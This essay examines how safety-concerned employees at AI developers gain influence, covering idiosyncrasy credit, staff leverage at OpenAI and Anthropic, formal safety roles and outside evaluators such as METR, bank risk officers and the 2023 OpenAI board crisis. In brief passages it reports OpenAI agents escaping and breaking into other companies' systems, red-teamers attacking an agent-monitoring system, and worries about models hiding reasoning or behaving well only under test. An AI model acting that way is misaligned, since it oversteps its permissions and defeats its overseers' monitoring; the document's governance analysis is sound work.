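The best-known account of how people earn standing is the psychologist Edwin Hollander's *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit* (1958). Hollander wanted to explain why leaders seem to uphold their group's norms and yet are the ones who change them. He argued that members first earn goodwill, which he called idiosyncrasy credit, by doing what the group expects and being good at what the group does. This goodwill later allows them to deviate. Each deviation uses some of it up, and when none is left, the others stop regarding the person as a member.

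Hollander thought that the same deviation uses up less credit for a high-status member than for a marginal one, so a famous researcher who calls a launch reckless loses less credit than a new employee who does the same. People also have separate credit in each group they belong to, so Mara may have plenty among evaluators and hardly any among product managers.

Hollander measures credit by how far a member can deviate before the group punishes them, so it is circular to say that a group tolerated someone because of their credit. To test the theory, a researcher has to vary competence and conformity separately from tolerance.

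In an experiment Hollander published in 1960, groups of male students, each with a confederate, worked through fifteen problems after agreeing on rules for reaching a joint answer. The confederate was nearly always right, and everybody knew it because the experimenter announced the result each time. In some groups the confederate also broke the rules, for instance by speaking out of turn or questioning majority decisions. The students followed his suggestions more as his record grew, but less readily if he had broken the rules from the start. A confederate who kept the rules at first could break them later and lose little influence.

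Later experiments gave mixed results. When Ralph Wahrman and Meredith Pugh repeated Hollander's study in 1972, the confederate had more influence the earlier he broke the rules, although the others disliked him for it. In their 1974 follow-up, breaking the rules did not help a woman in a group of men. In 1982 Robert Bray and two colleagues compared Hollander's strategy of conforming first with Moscovici's strategy of disagreeing consistently. Both had some effect, and conforming first did better in groups of men. A visible record of being right therefore seems to help, but it is much less certain that a person has to conform first.

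Mara's problem is that nobody announces the right answer after a launch.

### Credit where building models is what counts

According to Hollander, competence earns the most credit when it concerns the group's main activity, which at an AI developer is usually building better models. Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI’s Slack-driven evolution* summarises a former OpenAI engineer's account of the company, in which people were promoted for having good ideas and carrying them out well. Safety staff can also earn promotion this way, though a successful warning is harder to point to than a successful product idea.

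Safety researchers can earn credit with the product team without changing fields, because some safety work also improves the product. A model that follows instructions more reliably, for instance, is both safer and easier to sell. Qualities unrelated to the group's main activity, such as a reputation elsewhere or being good company, also earn credit, though Hollander expected them to matter less in groups with a definite task. Executives could also change what counts as an achievement, for example by promoting an evaluator for finding a flaw.

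A safety researcher may need less credit to make ordinary criticisms than she fears. Hollander distinguishes what a group expects of all its members from what it expects of someone in a particular role. He notes that a leader whose group expects innovation can lose status by playing safe. Similarly, colleagues expect an evaluator to find faults, and may think less of her if she never does. She needs credit mainly for objections that go beyond her job, such as an argument that the company should not train its next model.

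A researcher worried about safety could earn credit with her colleagues by joining in the work that worries her. Jacob Coxon had worked on pretraining, so his colleagues could hardly say that he didn't know how the company made its models. Such work may also give a researcher better evidence, and it shows that she wants to belong. Hollander thought a group would tolerate a leader's deviations only if it believed that the leader's wish to belong was strong and sincere.

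But if she is good at the work, she may help the company build the dangerous model sooner, which is harmful if her fears are right. Colleagues can also ask why she spent two years building something she considers reckless. She may also change, because after two years she has shares, friends on the team and some pride in the model, and there is always a more important launch to save her standing for. If she took the job only to gain a hearing, she is partly pretending to want to belong, and colleagues who find out may trust her less than if she had stayed on the safety team.

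### Why some researchers are expensive to lose

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist, explains the power of AI researchers by supply and demand. Thousands of people could do most of the jobs at an ordinary technology company, but an AI technologist once told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has grown since, but training a new expert takes years. The commentary mentions pay of $5 million or more a year for outstanding researchers. Curi reports that in 2025 competition between companies pushed pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions. An investor in OpenAI told her that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people.

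A company can pay a fortune for someone's work and still deny that he is entitled to raise certain subjects. Google rehired Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the design behind most language models, in a $2.7 billion deal that also gave it access to his start-up's technology. Before he left for OpenAI in June 2026, Google's managers deleted internal forum posts in which he gave his opinions on transgender identity and the war in Gaza, according to Exame's *OpenAI contrata lenda do Google e ex-assessor de IA de Trump* (2026). Those subjects have little to do with AI.

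### What staff pressure may have changed in 2026

Greg Brockman's cancelled donation to Leading the Future is the most striking concession that journalists have attributed to AI researchers. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections. It backs candidates who favour AI and opposes rules it thinks would unduly hold the technology back. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 and that the group expected the same again in early 2026. OpenAI employees saw the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, although Brockman had said he was giving in a personal capacity.

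According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, staff pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, in May to clarify the company's relationship with the group. On 1 June OpenAI stated publicly that no outside political group spoke for it. Ten days later Brockman told employees he felt terrible that the group had "become so much of a distraction for people here", and said he had no plans to give more. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely 2026) credits the employees with the reversal.

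The second payment was due by the end of March and was already late when staff confronted Lehane in May, which leaves some doubt about the confrontation's effect. Brockman may have been hesitating because of earlier complaints from employees, or for reasons of his own. Outsiders also claimed credit. Truthout's *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, as saying that "the pressure is working", by which he meant that progressives had made the group toxic to politicians. Still, Brockman's own message mentions the effect on people at OpenAI, which is reasonable evidence that they mattered to him, though not that he thought they were right.

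OpenAI also changed its position on state laws. In Illinois, it had supported a bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Some employees said they were disappointed, and within weeks the company withdrew its support and endorsed a stricter bill, SB 315, which requires more transparency. In California, Curi reports, it endorsed a bill on independent audits at the last moment. Researchers and other employees told her they had helped bring about these changes.

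An OpenAI spokesperson gave Curi a different explanation, saying that internal debate was good but that the company's positions ultimately depended on "what we're seeing in our own technology". Sources close to the companies added that executives were adapting to safety incidents and to public hostility towards AI. Once executives thought some regulation was inevitable, they tried to shape it.

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July could have influenced the decision in California, but not the earlier one in Illinois. Politics could explain both. Leading the Future, which had campaigned against state AI laws in 2025, also began to endorse some of them in 2026, even though it had no safety researchers threatening to leave. However, it may have been following OpenAI, one of whose executives had advised on its creation. Separating these explanations would require a company that faced the same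 politics and incidents but had no researchers threatening to leave.

At Anthropic, staff pressure concerned the company's dealings with the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its AI in weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision, because it did not consider the AI reliable enough. AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare* reports that the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract and later reached an agreement with OpenAI that allowed such use. Curi writes that researchers complicated Anthropic's later efforts to reach a deal. But the company's leaders had already refused such use themselves, so it is hard to say how much difference the staff made. The agreement with OpenAI also shows that leverage over one company achieves little when the customer can go to another.

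### "They can't afford to ignore us"

These events have encouraged the view that AI companies will heed their researchers' safety concerns because they cannot replace the researchers. The argument needs at least five premises:

1. AI developers depend on researchers whom they can't easily replace.
2. Enough of those researchers share the safety concern.
3. They would leave or stop working if the company ignored it.
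4. Meeting their demand would cost the company less than losing them.
5. A company that gives in has taken the concern seriously.

A company depends on some employees far more than others. Suppose that losing a leading researcher costs the company $50 million and losing a junior one costs $500,000. A 20% chance that the leading researcher will resign is then an expected loss of $10 million, the same as the cost of Mara's delay. Twenty junior researchers would all have to be certain to resign to match that. Many safety staff, even senior ones, are probably closer to the junior researcher in this respect, because a launch can proceed without them.

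The dependence may also shrink as AI does more of the research. If AI systems could make up for nine tenths of the work lost when a leading researcher resigned, her resignation would cost $5 million instead of $50 million, and the delay would not be justified even if she were certain to leave. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter was mainly about AI systems that design their own successors, and such systems would weaken the bargaining position of the people who signed it. A few of them could gain bargaining power for a while, since someone who directs a thousand AI researchers is worth more than someone who works alone. But fewer people would then have leverage, so executives would have fewer people to satisfy.

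The scarce researchers do not necessarily want caution. The clearest display of their power came in November 2023, when 770 OpenAI employees (Fortune, 2025) threatened to quit unless Sam Altman returned as chief executive. Some members of the board they opposed were worried about safety. Opinion at the company seems to have shifted in 2026. In July, a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC set up to oppose Leading the Future. That was less than 1% of Brockman's donation, so the employees' power did not come from their money. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) describes the resulting split between OpenAI's workers and its leadership.

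Researchers also have more leverage when they act together. If one leading researcher asks for the delay and has a 10% chance of leaving when refused, the expected loss is $5 million, and the company can take the risk. If ten such researchers ask, the expected loss is $50 million, but each of them has to know that the others will ask. In 2023, OpenAI's employees also had somewhere to go, because Microsoft's chief executive guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted to leave (Fortune, 2023). A researcher who wants the whole industry to slow down has a harder choice, because the companies that would pay her most are the ones whose work she wants to slow.

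Employees also cannot press their company about something they don't know about. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, criticises Anthropic for privately promoting a draft federal law that would have made it very hard to halt a dangerous AI project and would have overridden many state rules. He says the secrecy made it difficult for people inside or outside the company to object. After the draft leaked and drew fierce criticism online, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state rules. Wiblin thinks the announced changes are inadequate and urges staff to keep pressing the company.

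The documented concessions have so far required fairly little sacrifice. Brockman withheld his own money, and OpenAI endorsed laws that would also bind its competitors, but neither decision delayed a model. Delaying a model when competitors don't could hurt a company far more. The Brookings commentary concedes that perhaps no single employee could stop a release, because the executives control the budget.

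A concession also doesn't prove that the company has taken the concern seriously. Leading the Future still had Brockman's first $25 million, and $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. In October it was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). A spokesman for the Guardrails Alliance accused some industry leaders of paying "lip service to regulation" because they knew what the public thought.

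Using leverage can even damage a researcher's standing. If she threatens to leave, she shows colleagues that her wish to belong is conditional, and Hollander thought a group would tolerate deviation only from someone whose wish to belong looked sincere. A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, although a White House official praised the company as a partner. An executive who shares the source's view may give in this time and then hire people who are less likely to object. The Brookings commentary mentions that some companies feel an urge to hire only "true believers". Companies also limit what they will accept from people they need, and in October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over what it called a breach of trust.

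The justified conclusion is much narrower. A company will probably make a concession if enough of its scarce researchers want the same thing, know that they agree, can credibly threaten to leave, and ask for something the company can grant without serious harm to itself. Whether the company also comes to think they are right depends on other factors.

### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon's resignation. According to The Irish Times, it had begun as a small side project to create stronger safeguards. Such a group could give employees more leverage than they have individually, because members can find out how many others would act with them and can make the same demand of several companies at once. Involving several companies matters because executives usually object to a delay on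 the grounds that rivals would carry on.

A demand for a specific safeguard, such as an outside check on test environments before each training run, seems a better start than a demand for a general pause. It is easier for a company to accept, members who disagree about the pace of AI could all support it, and they can see whether the company has complied. The Brookings commentary goes further, suggesting that staff could lobby for a representative on the board or an elected council to advise executives.

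However, an executive who already suspects "the safety people" of divided loyalties may feel vindicated when he learns that they are organising across companies and meeting regularly with his competitors' employees. Supporting a cause can also take little commitment, so an executive learns little from signatures on an open letter about how many employees would resign. According to two people cited in The Irish Times, some AI workers joked about having lost count of the open letters they had signed and the safety chats they belonged to.

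### Staying or leaving

Mishkin told people at AI companies that they might be asking whether to leave too, and encouraged those who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". An employee who stays has information, access to the model and a say in many small decisions, and she can object more than once. If she leaves, the company may hire somebody less worried. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 researchers want more caution, and ten of those 20 resign. If the company replaces them with people who hold the same range of views as its original staff, two of the ten new hires will want more caution, and the total will fall from 20 to 12.

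This argument for staying is weaker for someone who never uses her influence, or whose work mostly speeds up what she fears. A researcher can always tell herself that she will speak up at the next launch. If the company could quickly find someone just as good at training models, her resignation would hardly slow it down, but she would also have had little leverage if she stayed.

People who leave can also say things in public that they would not say as employees, subject to any confidentiality agreement. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* describes Coxon's message as having broken through "in a way nothing else ever has". Few resignations will get nearly as much attention, and the next hundred would presumably get less. Wiblin wants more employees to object loudly, and sometimes to quit and speak out, partly because companies fear that their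 staff will see them as "the bad guys" and that recruits will stay away.

Where people go after leaving a company can matter as much as their leaving. Several people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic, some of them to build AI more safely. The Brookings commentary argues that such start-ups show that other approaches are viable and put pressure on the companies their founders left. But they also add competitors. Coxon also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, then resigned because he thought Anthropic, too, was caught in the race.

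Employees who leave over safety and those who stay can help each other. Executives have little reason to fear resignations if nobody resigns, so each departure over safety makes the next threat to resign more believable. Those who stay can then ask for something specific, as long as enough of them remain.

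## Formal roles with authority over safety

The powers of a formal office pass intact to the next person who holds it, unlike an employee's personal record and bargaining power. If every release needs the signature of a chief safety officer, a new officer can withhold it on her first day, before anyone knows whether she is good at the job. Max Weber called this legal-rational authority, in which people follow a decision because they accept the rules that put the decision-maker in charge, whatever they think of her personally.

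A formal role also changes how colleagues interpret an objection. They already expect a safety-concerned employee to find faults. If she has authority over releases, they also expect her to stop unsafe ones, and she will have to explain her silence if a launch goes wrong. A manager who agrees with her takes less risk in saying so, because the board has told everyone that she is entitled to ask questions. Colleagues also have to send her test results that they could withhold from someone who was only curious.

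Managers may not respect a safety officer even if she has a right to be heard. They may consider the post a nuisance, send her the files the evening before a launch and expect a signature by morning. And if the company gives the job to someone who thinks the risks are small, people who want more caution may be worse off than before, since the officer's approval now counts against them.

### The main designs

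The Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI is a committee of company staff. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks, the group reviews what a new model can do and how well its safeguards work, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk.

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee, which consists of directors, in May 2024 with Sam Altman as a member. In September it made the committee independent of management, with Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. When OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation, the attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions. One allowed the committee, which belongs to the foundation's board, to halt a model's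 release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds permitted it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's counterpart to OpenAI's framework. Under the May 2025 version, the officer approved decisions to train or release models, received reports of breaches of the policy, and had to tell the board about serious ones. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and choose some of its directors. The arrangement Anthropic published in 2023 lets them choose a growing number, eventually a majority.

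Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, proposed another role in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*. Internal auditors would check whether all the company's other risk controls work, and would report to the board instead of the chief executive. Banks and large listed companies usually have such a team.

In October 2026 Anthropic also gave "employee-like access" to a team from METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six-person team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

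| Role | Who appoints the holder | What the holder can see | What the holder can stop | Who can remove the holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group (OpenAI, 2025 framework) | OpenAI's leadership | Reports on models' capabilities and safeguards | Nothing; it recommends | OpenAI's leadership |
| Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI, 2025 conditions) | The foundation's board | Safety evaluations and other safety information from the company | The release of a model | The foundation's board |
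| Responsible Scaling Officer (Anthropic, 2025 policy) | Anthropic | Assessments of capabilities and safeguards; reports of breaches | Training or release that needs the officer's approval | Anthropic, as the employer |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic) | The existing trustees | Advance notice of some major company decisions | No individual launch; it chooses directors | A large majority of shareholders can change the trust |
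| Internal audit (Schuett's proposal) | The board | Whatever bears on risk management | Nothing; it reports to the board | The board |
| METR's team at Anthropic (2026) | Anthropic chooses its evaluators | Most internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Nothing; it publishes findings | Presumably Anthropic, by ending the arrangement |

At OpenAI, the people who know a new model best can only advise on its release. The directors can halt the release, but they depend on others to tell them about the model. Suppose a warning from Mara has to go through her team leader, the advisory group and the chief executive to reach the directors, and each has an 80% chance of passing it on. It then reaches the directors about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). If Mara can also go directly to an internal auditor who has an independent 80% chance of passing it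 on, the chance that the warning gets through by at least one route is about 90%.

Schuett's main argument for internal audit is that it would give the board a more accurate picture of the risks. He also acknowledges that auditors create friction and that a clean audit may make directors feel safer than they should. The team leader in the example may also have had a good reason to stop the warning, for instance because Mara had misread a log, and directors who receive every mistaken warning will soon stop reading them.

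*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes similar roles for a hypothetical project in which the United States government builds very capable AI itself. Technical teams would have to report certain capabilities at a level well below the one that halts development, so that leaders learn of a danger before they have to act on it. Both the technical staff and the leadership could call an emergency pause. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or block the training of new models. A company can quickly adopt the reporting rule and the emergency pause, but it cannot give its own board a power that a later board is unable to take away, which is why the conditions set by the attorneys general matter for OpenAI's committee.

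Anthropic has given the post of Responsible Scaling Officer to two of its co-founders in turn, first Sam McCandlish and then Jared Kaplan, who is also its chief science officer. A co-founder has plenty of what Hollander called idiosyncrasy credit, the freedom to depart from a group's norms that a member earns through past contributions, and colleagues would probably give him enough time to review their work. But Kaplan also helps direct the research whose results he has to approve, and he is hardly a member of a minority. A safety-concerned employee with no role in directing that research would not have this conflict, but colleagues might ignore her requests. The officer's powers also come from a policy that the board can rewrite.

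The Long-Term Benefit Trust is better protected, because the trustees choose their own successors and gain nothing from a higher share price. It is also much less directly involved in launch decisions. If the trustees think the company is careless, they can elect a different director at the next opportunity, but that will not give Mara her two weeks.

Who can remove the holder of a safety role may matter more than what the holder can stop. An officer who can veto any launch, but whom the chief executive can dismiss at will, can probably use the veto only once, so she will save it for something that seems worth losing her job over. An auditor who can't stop anything, but whom only the board can dismiss, could report unwelcome findings every quarter for years.

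### Evaluators with employee-like access

METR's team at Anthropic has no veto, so its influence depends on what it can publish. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. The evaluators therefore examine the confidential material and publish their evidence and conclusions. According to NDTV, Anthropic has no power to block what METR concludes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, though it may insist on removing narrowly defined kinds of detail. If METR thinks a removal unjustified, it is free to object in public as long as it keeps the detail itself secret.

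These terms followed hard bargaining. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open. Other evaluators get less favorable terms than METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

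METR has already published criticism of its host, Anthropic. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds that the report does not adequately support that conclusion, which is different from finding that the risk was high. According to METR's list of updates, it published this review in May and reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report in October and November, so the disagreement did not end the relationship. However, every company-specific review on the list since October 2025 concerns Anthropic or OpenAI. Companies that would react worse to criticism may not have invited a review.

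Evaluators could help a safety-concerned minority in two ways. Managers who would reject a warning from "the safety people" may accept it from an outsider, as some experiments on minority influence suggest. An evaluator who hears the same worry from several employees can also report it without naming any of them, provided employees feel free to talk. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

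OpenAI's dealings with METR show how much such details matter. After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July, the company let METR make a limited inquiry. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes friction over the inquiry's scope. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, told colleagues that METR would not see enough. Later, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. METR said that they found several new vulnerabilities and that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

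OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, including Korbak, and said they had mishandled sensitive information. Korbak said afterwards that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, and he wanted companies to set clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Even an evaluator who works in a company's offices will learn little if employees think they could be fired for talking to them.

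Anthropic staff are supposed to share information with METR, but not about model architecture (the internal design of the models), because a leak would help competitors. Yet Korbak and the other dismissed researchers had warned at OpenAI, among other concerns, that new architectures could hide more of a model's reasoning from the people who monitor it. An Anthropic employee with the same worry could not tell METR the most relevant part. METR could still notice the written reasoning getting shorter or less informative, but only after the company had built the model.

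### Hiring an auditor by 31 December

All the leading American developers have promised to let outsiders check their work. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: controls on the models themselves, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the internal team and the external reviewer. An arrangement like the one with METR presumably counts as the third layer.

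The deadlines were set later. After officials met the companies on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The commitment on the board committee is weaker, since the companies "will aim to" have it meet by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but that doesn't tell them what the auditor will be allowed to see. The accord also lets each company choose its own auditor.

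That choice worries experts cited by NDTV. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But even an unpaid evaluator can depend on a company for access, which gives it a reason not to annoy the people who grant it. METR acknowledged on its website, as quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that AI companies had given it computing credits, as well as non-public access during what it called informal pilots.

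A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how large this effect can be. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's environmental regulator on the audits of 473 industrial plants, which normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment can't separate the effect of who chose the auditor from the effects of the other changes. Still, an AI company that wanted its minority and its critics to believe its auditor could let someone else choose the auditor.

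Unlike METR, the Indian auditors could hold a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) fears that talk of auditing AI companies puts "the cart before the horse", because evaluators have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. The accord does not prescribe a testing method either. For now, an evaluator's verdict is more like a referee's opinion of a scientific paper than an accountant's signature, and a manager can reasonably disagree with it.

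### What banks learned about risk officers

Banks have had officers with a duty to slow down profitable business for decades. Some banks failed in 2008, so economists could compare them with the banks that survived. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli did this in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013). They built an index of the strength of risk management at large American bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and if the officer's pay was closer to the chief executive's. The index also included the experience and activity of the board's risk committee.

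Banks with a higher score before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better share performance during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next, measured as the average loss on a bank's shares over their worst 5% of trading days.

The pattern is consistent with the idea that banks listen more to a strong risk office. But banks choose their own risk officers, and a cautious board may both pay its risk officer well and avoid dubious mortgages. In that case, a reckless bank would gain little by copying the officer's title and salary. The researchers used the previous year's score, which helps to rule out that losses led banks to change their officers, and also compared each bank with itself over time. A change in a bank's culture could still have affected both the office and the loans, so the results don't establish that a strong risk office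 causes safer lending.

A related study by Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) suggests that the reporting line matters. During the crisis, American banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better returns than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive. The same objection applies, because boards that want to hear from their risk officers probably differ from other boards in other ways too.

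Matthew Hall, Anette Mikes and Yuval Millo asked why formally similar offices end up with different influence. For *How Do Risk Managers Become Influential?* (2015), they followed risk managers for several years at two large British banks, which they call Saxonbank and Anglobank. The two groups had much the same formal position, but Saxonbank's risk managers became involved in important decisions across the bank, while Anglobank's had little visibility beyond their speciality.

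Both groups were experts and built sophisticated tools for measuring risk. Saxonbank's risk managers also kept in close personal contact with decision-makers, adapted the tools to their needs, and helped them understand the results. The risk managers' expertise spread through reports and planning tools that other managers used, sometimes without a risk manager present. The researchers call this work toolmaking, and argue that formal position and good relationships cannot explain influence without it.

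For Mara, this might mean designing a one-page release report with the product managers, who would then ask for it before every launch. The report could also set a target score of the kind engineers had asked the ethics workers for. But it would still have no place to record a suspicion that the model behaves well only when it is being tested.

The study covers only two banks, though, and it explains who gained influence without showing that Saxonbank became any safer. Risk managers who spend years making themselves useful to the business may come to share its view of what risks are acceptable. Banks also learn about their mistakes from thousands of unpaid loans, and regulators require them to listen to their risk officers. An AI developer, by contrast, makes a few major releases a year, and the accident its safety officer fears most may never have happened anywhere.

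### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

No one in a company has more formal power than its board, and in November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors used that power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Shareholders could not outvote them because a nonprofit's board controlled the company, and few people disputed their legal right to dismiss him. Yet more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned. He was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were losing their seats.

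The board said that it removed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, which had made it hard for them to do their job. It cited no specific dispute about safety, and Emmett Shear, whom it appointed as interim chief executive, wrote that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Even so, people often cite these events as proof that staff will not accept a board that puts safety before growth.

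WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated the events for OpenAI, came to a similar conclusion. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI's new directors had commissioned the inquiry and did not release the full report. Helen Toner, a director who lost her seat, later said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well they worked. If she is right, the board's distrust of Altman extended to safety, even though no particular launch was at issue.

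The signatures are also a poor measure of how legitimate the staff thought the board was, because employees had other reasons to sign. Many were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and a company without its staff would have been worth very little. Microsoft had promised them jobs, so threatening to leave was less risky than it seemed. Many also trusted Altman and thought OpenAI would do more good with him.

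Fear may have led some employees to sign the letter. Toner said that employees believed they had to choose between Altman's return and the end of the company, and that some were afraid of what he would do if they opposed him. Anyone who had not signed by the second day could imagine him reading the list and noticing their absence. Suppose 250 employees sign out of conviction, another 250 sign once they see 200 names, and the remaining 270 sign once they see 450. The letter ends up with all 770 names, though only about a third of the staff would have signed without seeing other names first. The same mechanism that kept Mara's ten managers silent leads everyone to sign in this example. Nobody knows how many OpenAI employees signed for such reasons, since the company never held a secret ballot.

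The board also made its position worse. According to the summary of WilmerHale's findings, it acted quickly, without warning important people, investigating fully or giving Altman a chance to respond. It told the staff almost nothing about its reasons. Employees who had never thought about the directors' authority had to decide whether to accept it, with little to go on except their opinion of Altman. Ilya Sutskever, who voted for the dismissal and then signed the letter against it, testified in 2025 that he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way. He had misjudged validity, meaning what other people in the company would regard as appropriate.

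So the crisis leaves open how staff would treat a board that halted a dangerous release and explained why, but it does show that legal power was not enough. Although only the directors had the formal power to decide who sat on the board, employees could force them out because they were able to leave together. The same employees, or their counterparts at Anthropic, could use that leverage against a safety committee or directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

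A committee that delays a release asks much less of staff than a board that dismisses a popular founder. The shares keep most of their value, staff keep their leader, and the committee can publish its reasons the same day. If directors occasionally order a two-week delay and explain it well, they will learn how staff react before they need to order something larger, and staff will get used to such orders.

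### When the role serves the company

OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee soon after dissolving the Superalignment team, and Altman was one of the committee's first members. A sceptic could easily think the committee was meant to reassure the public. Critics call it "safety-washing" when a company uses safety work mainly to look responsible. On this view, a formal safety role makes the company seem more legitimate without doing the same for the safety concern.

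The suspicion has a long history in sociology. In 1977, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, and described the decoupling that Ali and colleagues later found in AI ethics work. Tammy MacLean and Michael Behnam (2010) studied what decoupling can lead to in an American life insurance company. Its compliance programme looked respectable from outside, but employees saw that it had little to do with how the company sold policies and stopped taking it seriously. Misleading sales practices became normal behind what the researchers call a legitimacy façade.

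A safety role without real authority can also leave the minority worse off than no role. When an engineer outside the safety team raises a worry, her manager can reply that the committee has already looked at the model. She then has to argue against the company's official safety experts as well as the launch date. Some participants in the study by Widder and colleagues reasoned like this manager, leaving ethics to the specialists.

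Colleagues who want to know whether a committee is real will look at whether it ever stops anything. Suppose a serious committee would delay one major release in ten, while a decorative one never delays any, and an employee starts out undecided between the two. After ten releases without a delay, the probability that the committee is serious has fallen to

0.9¹⁰ / (0.9¹⁰ + 1) ≈ 0.26

and after twenty it is about 11%. But this calculation assumes that a serious committee shows itself through delays. If engineers fix a flaw in March because they know that the committee would object in April, the committee has done its job and its record looks just like that of a decorative one. A company could remove the ambiguity by recording which changes its teams made before a review, and why.

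Decoupling is also hard to keep up once outsiders can compare what the company says with what it does. Letting METR publish gave Anthropic credibility that its own assurances could not have, but it also gave METR the means to embarrass the company, as happened in May. Employees who had found the February risk report unconvincing could then quote METR's review instead of their own opinion. They still could not make Anthropic change anything, because the review came with no right to a response. If the board committees envisaged in the accord publish what they required after each outside report and when the company complied, staff will be able to tell fairly quickly which of these roles have any authority.

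## Procedures that make room for disagreement

An AI developer can have a serious safety committee and still give employees no way to dispute its decisions. It needs a procedure for that, such as a rule that somebody must argue against every plan, or that somebody must respond to any employee who does. A procedure can get an objection into the minutes without improving anyone's opinion of the person who raised it, and some of the best-known procedures do little more than record objections.

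### The devil's advocate

In 1587 the Catholic Church made it somebody's job to argue against each candidate for sainthood. Companies borrow the idea when they ask an employee to play devil's advocate. The critic risks little, because everyone knows the criticism was assigned.

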